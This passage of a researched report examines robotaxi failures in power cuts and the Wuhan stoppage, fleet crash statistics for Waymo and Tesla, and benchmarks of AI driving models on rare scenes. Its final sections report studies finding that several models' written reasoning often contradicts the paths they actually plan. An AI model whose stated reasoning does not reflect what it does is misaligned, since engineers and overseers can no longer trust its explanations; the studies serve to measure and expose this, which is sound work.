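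In this example, a company would need at least 80 assistants to handle the requests during the power cut, but only about seven would be busy on an ordinary day. It is cheaper to reduce the number of requests the cars send. Waymo took this approach by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. A single update about the whole district can then replace hundreds of separate answers from assistants.

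This remedy only addresses power cuts. An earthquake or a sudden flood could cause a surge of different requests to remote assistants, and nobody has prepared a general solution. Removing the confirmation step also removes a chance to catch the car's mistakes, although remote assistants make mistakes too, as one did with a school bus in Austin.

### Robotaxis stranded in Wuhan

The largest stoppage in these sources happened in Wuhan, in central China, on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that robotaxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, Reuters (2026) reported. Baidu had over 1,000 cars in the city, according to ForkLog, so 100 cars would be at most a tenth of the local fleet.

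Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). GDN Online reports that the doors opened, but some people hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. One passenger needed half an hour to reach customer support. Police said nobody was hurt, though ForkLog cites a reporter who wrote that the stopped cars had caused crashes on highways.

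Police blamed a "system failure" and gave no details while the investigation continued. EVMagz reported that Apollo Go's customer service cited network abnormalities, but Baidu had not yet given an official explanation. Many cars stopped at about the same time in different places, which points to a shared cause, such as a server, network or software fault. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the cars had misread a road.

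The stoppage therefore doesn't show how well Baidu's models handle unusual roads. It was still a failure of the driving service, because a Level 4 car must be able to stop safely by itself. If a lost connection caused the stoppage, the cars should still have been able to find somewhere better to stop. China responded by suspending new robotaxi licences and preventing companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

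### When stopping is the hazard

The danger posed by a stopped car depends mainly on the speed of the traffic behind it and how far ahead other drivers can see. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 18 metres to stop from 30 kilometres an hour and about 69 metres from 80. If a lorry or a bend hides a stationary robotaxi until it is 50 metres away, a driver travelling at 30 stops easily, but one travelling at 80 hits it at nearly 60 kilometres an hour. Elevated roads often have no shoulder for the car to pull onto and nowhere for its passengers to walk.

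Neither pulling over nor stopping in the lane is a safe default. The Cruise car would have done much less harm if it had remained stopped in its lane, but in Wuhan the problem was that cars did stay in their lanes.

A car needs some understanding of the scene to choose between these responses, and it often has to choose just after it has misunderstood the scene. Asking a person helps if the car can safely wait for an answer. The Cruise car needed to wait a few seconds for its remote assistants but didn't, and many of the Waymo cars in San Francisco blocked the road while they waited. A car could handle both cases better if it kept looking for a safe place to stop throughout the trip, so that it already had one when something went wrong, although there may be none on a long bridge.

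### Crashes without a rate

Case reports can show how a failure happened, but not how often to expect one, because investigators write them when somebody has been hurt or traffic has stopped. They don't write reports about the times a car avoided a crash, such as when Uber's cars avoided hitting people with bicycles.

A reliable rate is hard to calculate from one crash, even a well-documented one. Uber's route in Tempe was an 11.2-mile loop, so 50,000 trips come to about 560,000 miles. One death in that distance would be an alarming rate, but singling out that route because the death happened there is misleading, since Uber also tested on four other routes in the area and in four other places. A single event is also very weak statistical evidence, compatible with a long-run average of about 0.03 to 5.6 such events over the same distance.

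Waymo reported 7,000 successful crossings but not how many other attempts ended with a car stuck at a junction. The failure rate would be about 1 percent if there were 70 such attempts and about 9 percent if there were 700.

Which cases become known also depends on what companies record and disclose. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Sometimes it isn't clear which system was driving. After a Tesla passed through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 and hit a patrol car, the main evidence that FSD was on came from the driver, who reportedly said he had been asleep.

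Cruise's handling of the San Francisco crash is a more serious example. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. At the briefings, Cruise played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging aloud, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. The California DMV suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. Without the video and the outside inquiry, the public record might have described the crash as a collision caused by a human driver.

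NHTSA has asked Tesla how many miles its cars have driven in each mode each month since July 2024. Dividing FSD crashes by FSD miles would give an overall crash rate for FSD. Calculating a rate for glare and fog would also require the miles driven in those conditions, which the mileage request does not cover.

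## What fleet crash statistics show about rare events

Researchers can calculate a failure rate from a large fleet's mileage and crash reports, but not from crash investigations alone. Waymo publishes how far its driverless cars travel, and since 2021 NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. These records show that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on ordinary city streets, but they contain very little data on floods, closed freeway lanes or anything else that a car encounters once in millions of miles.

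### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta with the record that average local drivers would have had over the same distance. Its published percentages and differences imply these totals:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
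| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's own count and treat the human figure as exact. The human figure is really an estimate, which Waymo builds in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
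2. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. A collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population, but a collision with a robotaxi usually involves only one from the fleet. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.
3. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ greatly within a city.
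4. For injury crashes, it adds an allowance for the estimated 32 percent that nobody reports to the police.

The fourth step raises the human injury figure by nearly half. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

The serious-injury figure is the least settled. According to figures Waymo published at the time, its count was also about three at the end of 2025, after 170.7 million miles. Its cars may have driven another 100 million miles since then without a serious-injury crash, but the count could also rise later, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report.

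Waymo's researchers published earlier versions of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) notes that the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types.

Insurance claims give similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo's advantage therefore doesn't come mainly from newer cars.

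### An independent check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. The researchers read written accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, 64 met this standard. Over about 50 million miles, the Waymo rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. For injury crashes, the Waymo rate was 81 percent lower.

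Companies had to report even scrapes that a human driver would have ignored, so a raw count of robotaxi reports is almost useless for comparing robotaxis' safety with that of human drivers. If the researchers had counted all 372 crashes, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate.

The two studies agree on the direction of the result, but their estimates of the human crash rate differ greatly. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27. The lower figure covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, and does not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be a 47 percent reduction from that figure, rather than 90 percent from Waymo's benchmark. The 47 percent figure probably understates the reduction, but the size of the reduction clearly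 depends on the benchmark.

Empty cars also make Waymo's injury figures look better. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang found that empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers in the share of crashes that injured someone. Empty cars cannot explain the similar reduction in airbag deployments, since Waymo's airbags fire whether or not the car has passengers.

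The breakdown by crash type is more relevant to atypical roads. A car that often misjudged strange objects or the edge of the road should have many single-vehicle crashes. Waymo had two such crashes with injuries, when human drivers would have had 72. Jang compared the mix of crash types across all US driverless operators with that of human drivers, which requires no mileage figures. The driverless cars' share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on how he counted.

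Fleet crash statistics are good evidence that driverless cars do not regularly have serious crashes on ordinary streets because something looks unusual. They are weaker evidence about mild failures. Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because faulty software made them hit chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Such collisions can be frequent without much affecting the number of injuries.

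Waymo's smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injuries compared with an expected 169. In most of the reportable rear-end crashes in the IIHS study, another vehicle hit the Waymo car. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40 percent less often than cars driven by humans, but the uncertainty interval ranges from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more often. Some of these crashes may have happened because the Waymo car stopped where the driver behind did not expect it to.

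### Tesla and other services

Tesla's early robotaxi record in Austin looked poor, with 14 reported crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Most or all of those miles were driven with a safety monitor on board. Fortune (2026) calculated that this crash rate was four times the human rate using Tesla's own baseline, and eight times using a baseline of one crash every 500,000 miles.

The second baseline is close to the national number of police-reported crashes per mile, so it seems to be based on crashes rather than crashed vehicles, the error that Waymo's second step avoids. Counting crashed vehicles would reduce the ratio to about five, and allowing for the many minor crashes that people never report would reduce it further. Tesla's cars probably crashed more often than human drivers in those months, but how much more is uncertain.

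Tesla has since published a much better record. Between 22 January and 18 October 2026, its robotaxis drove 3.1 million miles with nobody supervising from inside the car, and it reported no injuries or airbag deployments, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. If that estimate is right, luck alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. But only 113,000 of those miles were in rain. Average drivers would have had about a third of one injury crash over that distance, so the lack of injuries is almost no evidence that the robotaxis are safer than human drivers in rain.

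The total also excludes miles with safety monitors on board, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. In a small example of a crash on an atypical surface, a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, drove into a large water-filled pothole in a car park at 5 mph in August 2026 with a safety monitor on board. The median speed in the 43 crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis is 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway.

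In five of Tesla's crashes a remote operator had taken control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, so these weren't failures of the driving software. One operator hit a construction barrier at 9 mph and another drove into a metal fence. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate. Waymo said in February 2026 that its remote staff only advise its cars and had never driven one in service.

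One company's good safety record is weak evidence that another company's cars are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared services in San Francisco and found that Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's did so considerably more often. Cruise had driven only about 750,000 driverless miles at the time. Teoh and colleagues point out that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage, and no national rule requires them to.

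Crash reports are hard to compare between companies. For driverless cars, Waymo listed the operator as "none", while Cruise listed a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only reports with the operator marked "none" left 455 crashes from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. In June 2025, NHTSA also raised the minimum damage for a reportable crash, so a change in the number of reports around that date may be unrelated to safety.

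### Conditions missing from the averages

Several of Waymo's best-known failures are not counted in its crash comparison. A flood swept one car into a creek in San Antonio, which is outside the five areas the comparison covers. The cars that entered closed freeway lanes were on roads the comparison excludes. The cars that passed school buses, or stood at dark traffic lights in San Francisco, generally did not hit anything, so there was no crash to count.

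Waymo also chooses which roads to serve and when to stop serving them. Suppose that human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 30 in severe storms, and that 1 percent of their miles are in storms. Their average is:

0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 30 = 3.27

A fleet that drives as well as people do but parks during storms would have a rate of 3.00, so it would appear 8 percent safer without driving better in any weather. With these invented figures, parking in storms falls far short of explaining an 80 percent reduction. But the fleet's average would be the same even if its cars drove very badly in storms, because they would never drive in one.

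Waymo's adjustment for location does not solve this problem, because the available mileage for human drivers is an annual average and cannot be matched to the hours when Waymo paused. Waymo says none of the cities in its comparison has appreciable snowfall. The IIHS study found that about 3 percent of Waymo's crashes (2 of 64) were on wet roads, compared with 5 percent of human drivers' crashes, but nobody knew how many miles either had driven on wet roads.

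Crash statistics leave out the many failures that never lead to a crash. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. A Waymo that blocks a junction does not appear in a crash comparison unless something hits it, even if it delays an ambulance and the patient dies.

Illegal driving can also be missing from crash statistics because it doesn't always cause a crash. NHTSA is considering a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the petition lists four incidents and no crashes.

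Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many challenging situations, or their crash rate would not be so low. This is convincing for the examples it gives, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car and a driver running a red light, because a large fleet meets those regularly, but the argument is weaker for rarer events. Waymo also says it deals with "one in a million events" every week. At 50 million miles a quarter, its cars would meet something that occurs once in a million miles about four times a week.

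### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a fleet drives n miles without a certain kind of event, and that the true rate of such events is r per mile. If they happen independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. With 95 percent confidence, therefore:

true rate ≤ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used the same reasoning to ask how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need:

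3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's mileage passed that figure soon after June 2026, but the calculation only holds if nobody dies in any crash involving the fleet, whoever causes it. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national death rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

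The numbers are much worse for a particular kind of rare event. Take something that a car meets once in 10 million miles, such as a burst water main that floods an underpass. In 200 million miles, a fleet would meet it about 20 times. If p is the chance that a car mishandles one encounter, the chance of a clean record over all 20 is (1 − p)^20. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

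A fleet that handles all 20 encounters without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of about one in seven. To bring the upper limit down to 1 percent, the fleet would need about 300 encounters without a failure, or 3 billion miles. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than 13 years to reach that total. By then it would have replaced the software many times, so the early encounters would be evidence about old versions.

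A company could reach 300 encounters much faster by flooding a test track or simulating the event, but the result would then depend on how closely the test resembled a real flood. Grouping similar events would also help, for example by counting a burst main, a storm and an overflowing river all as floods, but this assumes that a car that handles one will handle the others.

Failures in such an event would also barely change the overall crash rate. If Waymo's cars had an additional injury crash every time they encountered it, their rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 injury crashes per million miles. The reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82 to about 80 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

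However, the overall rate does put an upper limit on the combined harm from all rare events. Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles include every cause, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. If there were 30 kinds of event like the one above, and every occurrence led to an injury crash, those alone would add 3 injury crashes per million miles. Rare events therefore cause far fewer injury crashes than that on the streets and in the weather where Waymo operates. They could still cause more elsewhere, or many at once in a disaster that has not happened yet.

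### People in the same conditions

A robotaxi's failure in a flood is worse than human driving only if people would have done better. People also make the three best-documented mistakes in Waymo's recalls, and they make them often:

- **Floodwater.** The US National Weather Service attributes more than half of flood drownings to people driving into dangerous water.
- **School buses.** The national association of state school-transport directors asks bus drivers to count illegal passes on a single day each year. Its estimates for a whole school year have been around 40 million. With about 480,000 buses and 180 school days, that is roughly one illegal pass for every two days that a bus is in service.
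- **Work zones.** Federal Highway Administration figures for the early 2020s show around 100,000 crashes a year in work zones, with about 900 deaths.

These totals show that the human standard is low, but they don't show whether human drivers or self-driving cars do better. Comparing the two would require counting encounters as well as failures, including all the drivers who turned round at the water or stopped for the bus, and nobody collects this data nationally.

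School buses are the easiest case to estimate. Suppose a bus makes 20 stops a day and ten drivers have to wait at each one. With 200 encounters and about half an illegal pass a day, drivers would fail around 1 time in 400. If Waymo's cars had 1,000 such encounters a week and failed as often as people, they would pass two or three buses illegally every week. The known violations in Austin and Atlanta are not obviously more frequent than that, so Waymo's cars may be better than people at this despite their repeated failures. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how many of its "thousands" of weekly encounters with school buses involved flashing lights.

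Work zones are harder to compare because the human figures are crash counts, while most of the known Waymo failures are entries into a closed lane without a crash. A human driver who enters a closed lane and leaves without crashing usually leaves no record. Floods are even harder to compare because the human figure is a share of drownings, and the San Antonio car was empty.

The average driver is also a debatable standard. Teoh and colleagues observe that the human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a car "safe". A sober, attentive driver would be a higher standard, and one that paying passengers may reasonably expect, but nobody has reliable mileage figures for such drivers.

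### Does a low crash rate outweigh odd failures?

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues that people should judge driverless cars by their overall rate, using "consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not a viral video, as quoted by Smart Cities Dive. On this view, an odd failure matters only as much as the harm it causes. Waymo's 183 injury crashes already include any that odd failures caused on the streets it covers, and human drivers would still have had 841 more.

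The opposing view is that new kinds of failure should be considered separately, partly because cars with identical software share their faults. A fleet with a good record in dry years could therefore have dozens of failures in one wet afternoon. Passengers also have less control than drivers, because a driver can turn round if the water looks too deep, while a robotaxi passenger can only ask the car to stop.

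On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. By the company's account, the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6. The child had minor injuries. In the fleet statistics this is one injury crash, and many human drivers might have hit the child harder. But an average over 271 million miles cannot show whether the car was cautious enough beforehand. That is the subject of the inquiry described in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which notes that it was drop-off time and that children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

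Adkins's view is a well-supported reason to keep driverless cars on the city streets where they have a long record. Waymo's figures imply about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than with human drivers, or 155 fewer in a quarter at its recent mileage. Suspending the whole service for three months over a rare fault could therefore cause more injuries than it prevented, if passengers travelled with average human drivers instead.

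The same figures are a poor reason to let the cars drive in conditions that the record doesn't cover. A regulator can restrict a service in those conditions and leave the rest running, as California did with its freeway ban.

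## Tests of general-purpose AI models on rare driving scenes

No fleet will meet every kind of rare event often enough to learn it from experience, so some developers are trying to use knowledge from outside driving. General-purpose AI models learn from text, images and video about almost everything, including floods, sofas and overturned lorries. Such a model could drive the car itself, advise a faster model that drives, or generate rare scenes for training the driving model. Most published tests cover the first use. They suggest that broad knowledge is a useful starting point, but that a model still needs training on driving before it can use that knowledge to plan a good path.

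### General models that drive

Waymo's research model EMMA adapts Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to plan a car's path. According to *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a 2025 talk by Waymo engineer Vanhoucke, EMMA takes in camera images and text describing the car's recent movements and a route command such as "turn left". It outputs the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds.

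Vanhoucke also shows how a general vision-language model responded to a street scene in which a car lying on its roof blocked tram tracks. The model identified the emergency workers, and its advice was to slow down, prepare to stop and take another route if possible. This advice is sensible, but driving also requires working out exactly where the car should be in three seconds' time.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, introduced a benchmark that tests this on rare scenes from Waymo's own driving. It contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. To measure how rare such scenes are, the researchers ran their search method on 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. Automatic rules and AI models kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers accepted about 30 percent of those, leaving roughly 0.03 percent of the total. (Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for the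 related competition, gives 0.003 percent, which does not fit these numbers.)

A share of 0.03 percent is about one mile in 3,300, so a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter would cover about 15,000 such miles. Individual kinds of event are much rarer. The benchmark groups them into 11 categories, including construction, cyclists and "foreign object debris", which covers animals, furniture and flooded roads.

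The benchmark is easier than encountering something unknown for the first time, because models can train on 2,037 of the segments before the test. The search relied on labels from Waymo's recognition software, so it may have missed objects that the software failed to detect.

### How the rater score works

For each scene, the model plans the next five seconds, starting when the driver has to make a decision. To allow for more than one good path, trained raters select three possible paths, at least one of them good, and score each from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for each problem with safety, the law or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving.

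The model's path receives the score of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. At 11 metres a second or more, this means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. The limits shrink by up to half at lower speeds. Outside them the score drops quickly:

score = rater's score × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the error divided by its limit, in whichever direction gives the larger result. If a model's path is 1.3 metres to the side of a 10-rated path at three seconds but within the limits at five, it scores 5.0 at three seconds and 10 at five, for an average of 7.5.

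No path can score less than 4, so a path into a crowd scores the same as a harmless detour that no rater considered. A model could average 8 by matching a perfect path in two thirds of the scenes and scoring 4 in the rest, so a high average does not rule out frequent serious mistakes.

The rater score is still better than distance error alone. *WOD-E2E* (2026), a supplement to the original paper, describes a simulation in which the car followed the rated paths and the surrounding traffic reacted. The rater score picked the same best path as the simulator's measures, such as collisions and leaving the road, 82 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for distance error. The simulation tested the scoring of fixed paths, so it doesn't show whether a model can recover from its own errors. Guan and colleagues warn that preference scores also depend on the raters' instructions, and that training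 on such a score can overfit to its thresholds. Several of the leading models were trained on the rater score.

### Results on Waymo's rare scenes

The best published results come from Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GGDriver*, and Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMA*. These are scores on the 1,505 test scenes, whose ratings Waymo keeps private:

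| Model | Language model? | Rater score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.557 |
| Poutine, leader of the 2025 competition | Yes | 7.986 |
| RAP, two versions combined | No | 8.043 |
| DriveMA | Yes | 8.079 |
| GGDriver | No | 8.110 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, with adjusted use of its reasoning | Yes | 8.135 |

The gap between the top two is too small to mean much. If scores for single scenes vary by about 2 points around the average, an average over 1,505 scenes has an uncertainty of about 0.05 from chance alone.

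GGDriver is evidence that a model can do well on these scenes without language. It generates 64 possible paths, works out which parts of the camera images each path would cross, and examines those parts in fine detail before ranking the paths. It still relies on broad pretraining, because it starts from DINOv2, the general-purpose image model that PixOOD also uses. Its results are less impressive in closed-loop driving, where its actions affect the situations it faces next. Its closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive was 72.2, compared with about 78 for Orion, which uses a language model.

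In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) measured how much driving training improves a general-purpose model. They started with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. Without driving training, it scored 5.59 on the benchmark's validation scenes, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 5.40. Both scores are closer to the minimum of 4 than to the trained models' scores.

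The researchers then trained the smaller model on recordings from an 83-hour collection of ordinary driving in Japan, and its score on the rare American scenes rose to 7.74. Training on Waymo's rare scenes as well raised it to 8.12. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary driving in another country, where people drive on the other side of the road. This is encouraging evidence that driving skill can carry over, but weaker evidence that broad knowledge caused the gain, because Rowe and colleagues did not use the same Japanese recordings to train a model that lacked general pretraining.

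The path the car actually took scored 8.13 on the same scenes, almost the same as the trained model. This does not show that the model drives as well as a person, because the recordings include autonomous as well as human driving, and staying close to a good path for five seconds is much easier than completing a trip.

When Rowe and colleagues left written explanations out of the training data, the model's score fell from 8.12 to 7.94. But the fully trained model scored slightly lower, at 8.08, when it wrote out its reasoning before each plan than when it didn't.

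Training on driving may also erase some useful general knowledge. *FROST-Drive* keeps the image-processing part of a vision-language model fixed while training other parts to plan. On Waymo's scenes, this worked significantly better than retraining the whole model.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 is the clearest case of transfer, because NVIDIA trained it with cameras and a vehicle unlike Waymo's. Seo and Joa left the model unchanged and used fixed rules to convert Waymo's images into the model's input format and the model's paths into ones that suit Waymo's car. It scored 8.24 on 358 validation scenes before they adjusted anything else. Alpamayo has had both general pretraining and extensive training on driving, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

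### Unfamiliar roads in Germany

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested published models on a new dataset, KITScenes LongTail, without training them on it first. The dataset has 1,000 nine-second scenes from Karlsruhe and other parts of south-west Germany. They include road closures, accidents, roadworks, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 kilometres an hour. Some scenes are ordinary junctions, and few people would call night driving rare, so the test is milder than the dataset's name suggests.

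Each scene comes with an instruction, such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and three reference paths. The score depends on which reference the model's path most resembles:

- 10 for a path like the expert driver's.
- 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed.
- 4 for a reasonable path that ignores the instruction.
- 3.5 for a path that resembles none of the references.
- 1 for leaving the road without a crash.
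- 0 for a crash.

A partial match earns proportionally less, and an uncomfortable path can lose up to 2 points. A path also scores 0 if it does not fit the car's current motion. Since each scene has only three references, a path into a wall can score 3.5 if none of the three shows that crash.

Two end-to-end models without language reasoning, UniAD and DMAD, averaged 3.29 and 3.52 on the 400 test scenes. Among general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.05 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 4.18. Alpamayo 2, a reasoning model that NVIDIA trained for driving, scored highest, at 5.06. But its median score was 3.5, so it often failed to match any acceptable path.

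The pattern has exceptions. AutoVLA, another reasoning model with driving training, scored 3.13, below both end-to-end models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 3.57, barely above DMAD, and Molmo2-ER, a small model for robots, scored 2.15.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reasoning or general knowledge, because the models differ in size and training data. UniAD, a research model from 2023, was originally trained on nuScenes, which has about 5.6 hours of driving, whereas NVIDIA's open dataset for the Alpamayo project has about 1,700 hours. The instructions may also disadvantage older planners if those planners accept only "left", "right" or "straight".

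Camera input, by contrast, favoured the driving-trained reasoning models, which received images from all the cameras, while the general models received a single front image. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash beat UniAD and DMAD without any view to the side or rear. Flash and Haiku are also their makers' smaller, faster models, so the results probably understate what general models can do when speed and cost do not matter.

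A second benchmark gives a different ranking. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 rare scenes from four American cities for *nuReasoning*. UniAD scored 55.7 out of 100 after training on these scenes, while Alpamayo 1.5, which had not trained on them, scored 50.5. An older specialised model can evidently outperform a newer reasoning model after training on the right data.

Much of Alpamayo's deficit came from the scoring formula, which gives the most weight to similarity to the recorded driver. Alpamayo scored 33.8 on similarity, against UniAD's 48.8. It was slightly better at avoiding at-fault collisions, scoring 90.3 against UniAD's 88.9. UniAD's training may therefore have taught it the local driving style more than safer driving.

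Both benchmarks are open-loop tests. Wagner and colleagues compared their score with closed-loop driving scores for one model in CARLA and found a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was weaker for distance error, but even 0.59 leaves about two thirds of the variation in driving scores unexplained.

### When the reasoning and the path disagree

Wagner and colleagues also checked whether the models' planned paths matched their written reasoning. In one example, a model wrote that the right side of the lane was closed ahead and proposed slowing down and steering slightly left, but its planned path went straight on at the same speed.

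The researchers extracted four actions from each text: steering and acceleration for the first three seconds and for the last two. A small language model matched the wording of each to a standard action, and the researchers compared these actions with the movements in the planned path. Depending on the model, at least one of the four actions did not match the path in 50 to 97 percent of scenes. For general models, mismatches were about as common when they wrote in Spanish or Chinese.

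Requiring all four actions to match makes the problem look worse than counting single actions would. OneVL matched 77 percent of individual actions. If matches were independent, all four would match in 0.77^4, or 35 percent, of scenes, close to the 39 percent the researchers found. Misread wording is a less likely explanation for the low figure. The matching method was 99 percent accurate on English paraphrases, although it may be less accurate on a full paragraph of reasoning than on a short phrase.

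To find out which side of the disagreement was better, the researchers used a simple mathematical model of a car's motion to convert the stated actions into a path, then scored that path too. The third column below shows how often the stated actions scored higher when the two disagreed, excluding ties.

| Model | All four actions agree (%) | Stated actions better (%) | Score of model's own path | Score with stated actions |
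|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 28.6 | 86.0 | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 39.1 | 80.0 | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9 | 46.2 | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0 | 37.9 | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3 | 75.8 | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 43.5 | 67.9 | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.7 | 79.8 | 2.15 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9 | 60.5 | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33.4 | 67.6 | 4.18 | 4.31 |
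| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7 | 85.1 | 3.57 | 3.89 |

The stated actions did better than the models' own paths for eight of the ten models. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models plan well in words but are bad at converting the plan into a path. Consistent with this, the largest improvements came from models with very poor paths, such as Molmo2-ER, which often just copied the car's past movements.

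For GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the improvements were no larger than the normal variation between runs. Part of the benefit may also come from the motion model rather than from better reasoning, because the researchers had tuned the motion model, but not the AI models' own paths, to expert driving in other scenes from the same dataset.

Alpamayo shows the opposite pattern. Its two versions planned the best paths in the test, but those paths matched the models' own text in only about 15 percent of scenes. Both versions did worse when the researchers used the actions stated in the text.

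### Removing or corrupting the reasoning

Wagner and colleagues then tested whether the written reasoning affected the path. They hid the reasoning from the part of Alpamayo that generates the path, and stopped AutoVLA and OneVL from producing it. Scores hardly changed. Alpamayo 1.5 went from 4.69 to 4.81, Alpamayo 2 from 5.06 to 5.10 and AutoVLA from 3.13 to 3.30, while OneVL fell from 3.91 to 3.85.

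Another test gradually increased the randomness of Alpamayo's word choices until the text was nonsense. Agreement between text and path collapsed, but most paths remained sensible. The path generator seems to get most of its information directly from the camera images, so engineers cannot safely treat the text as an explanation of the car's behaviour.

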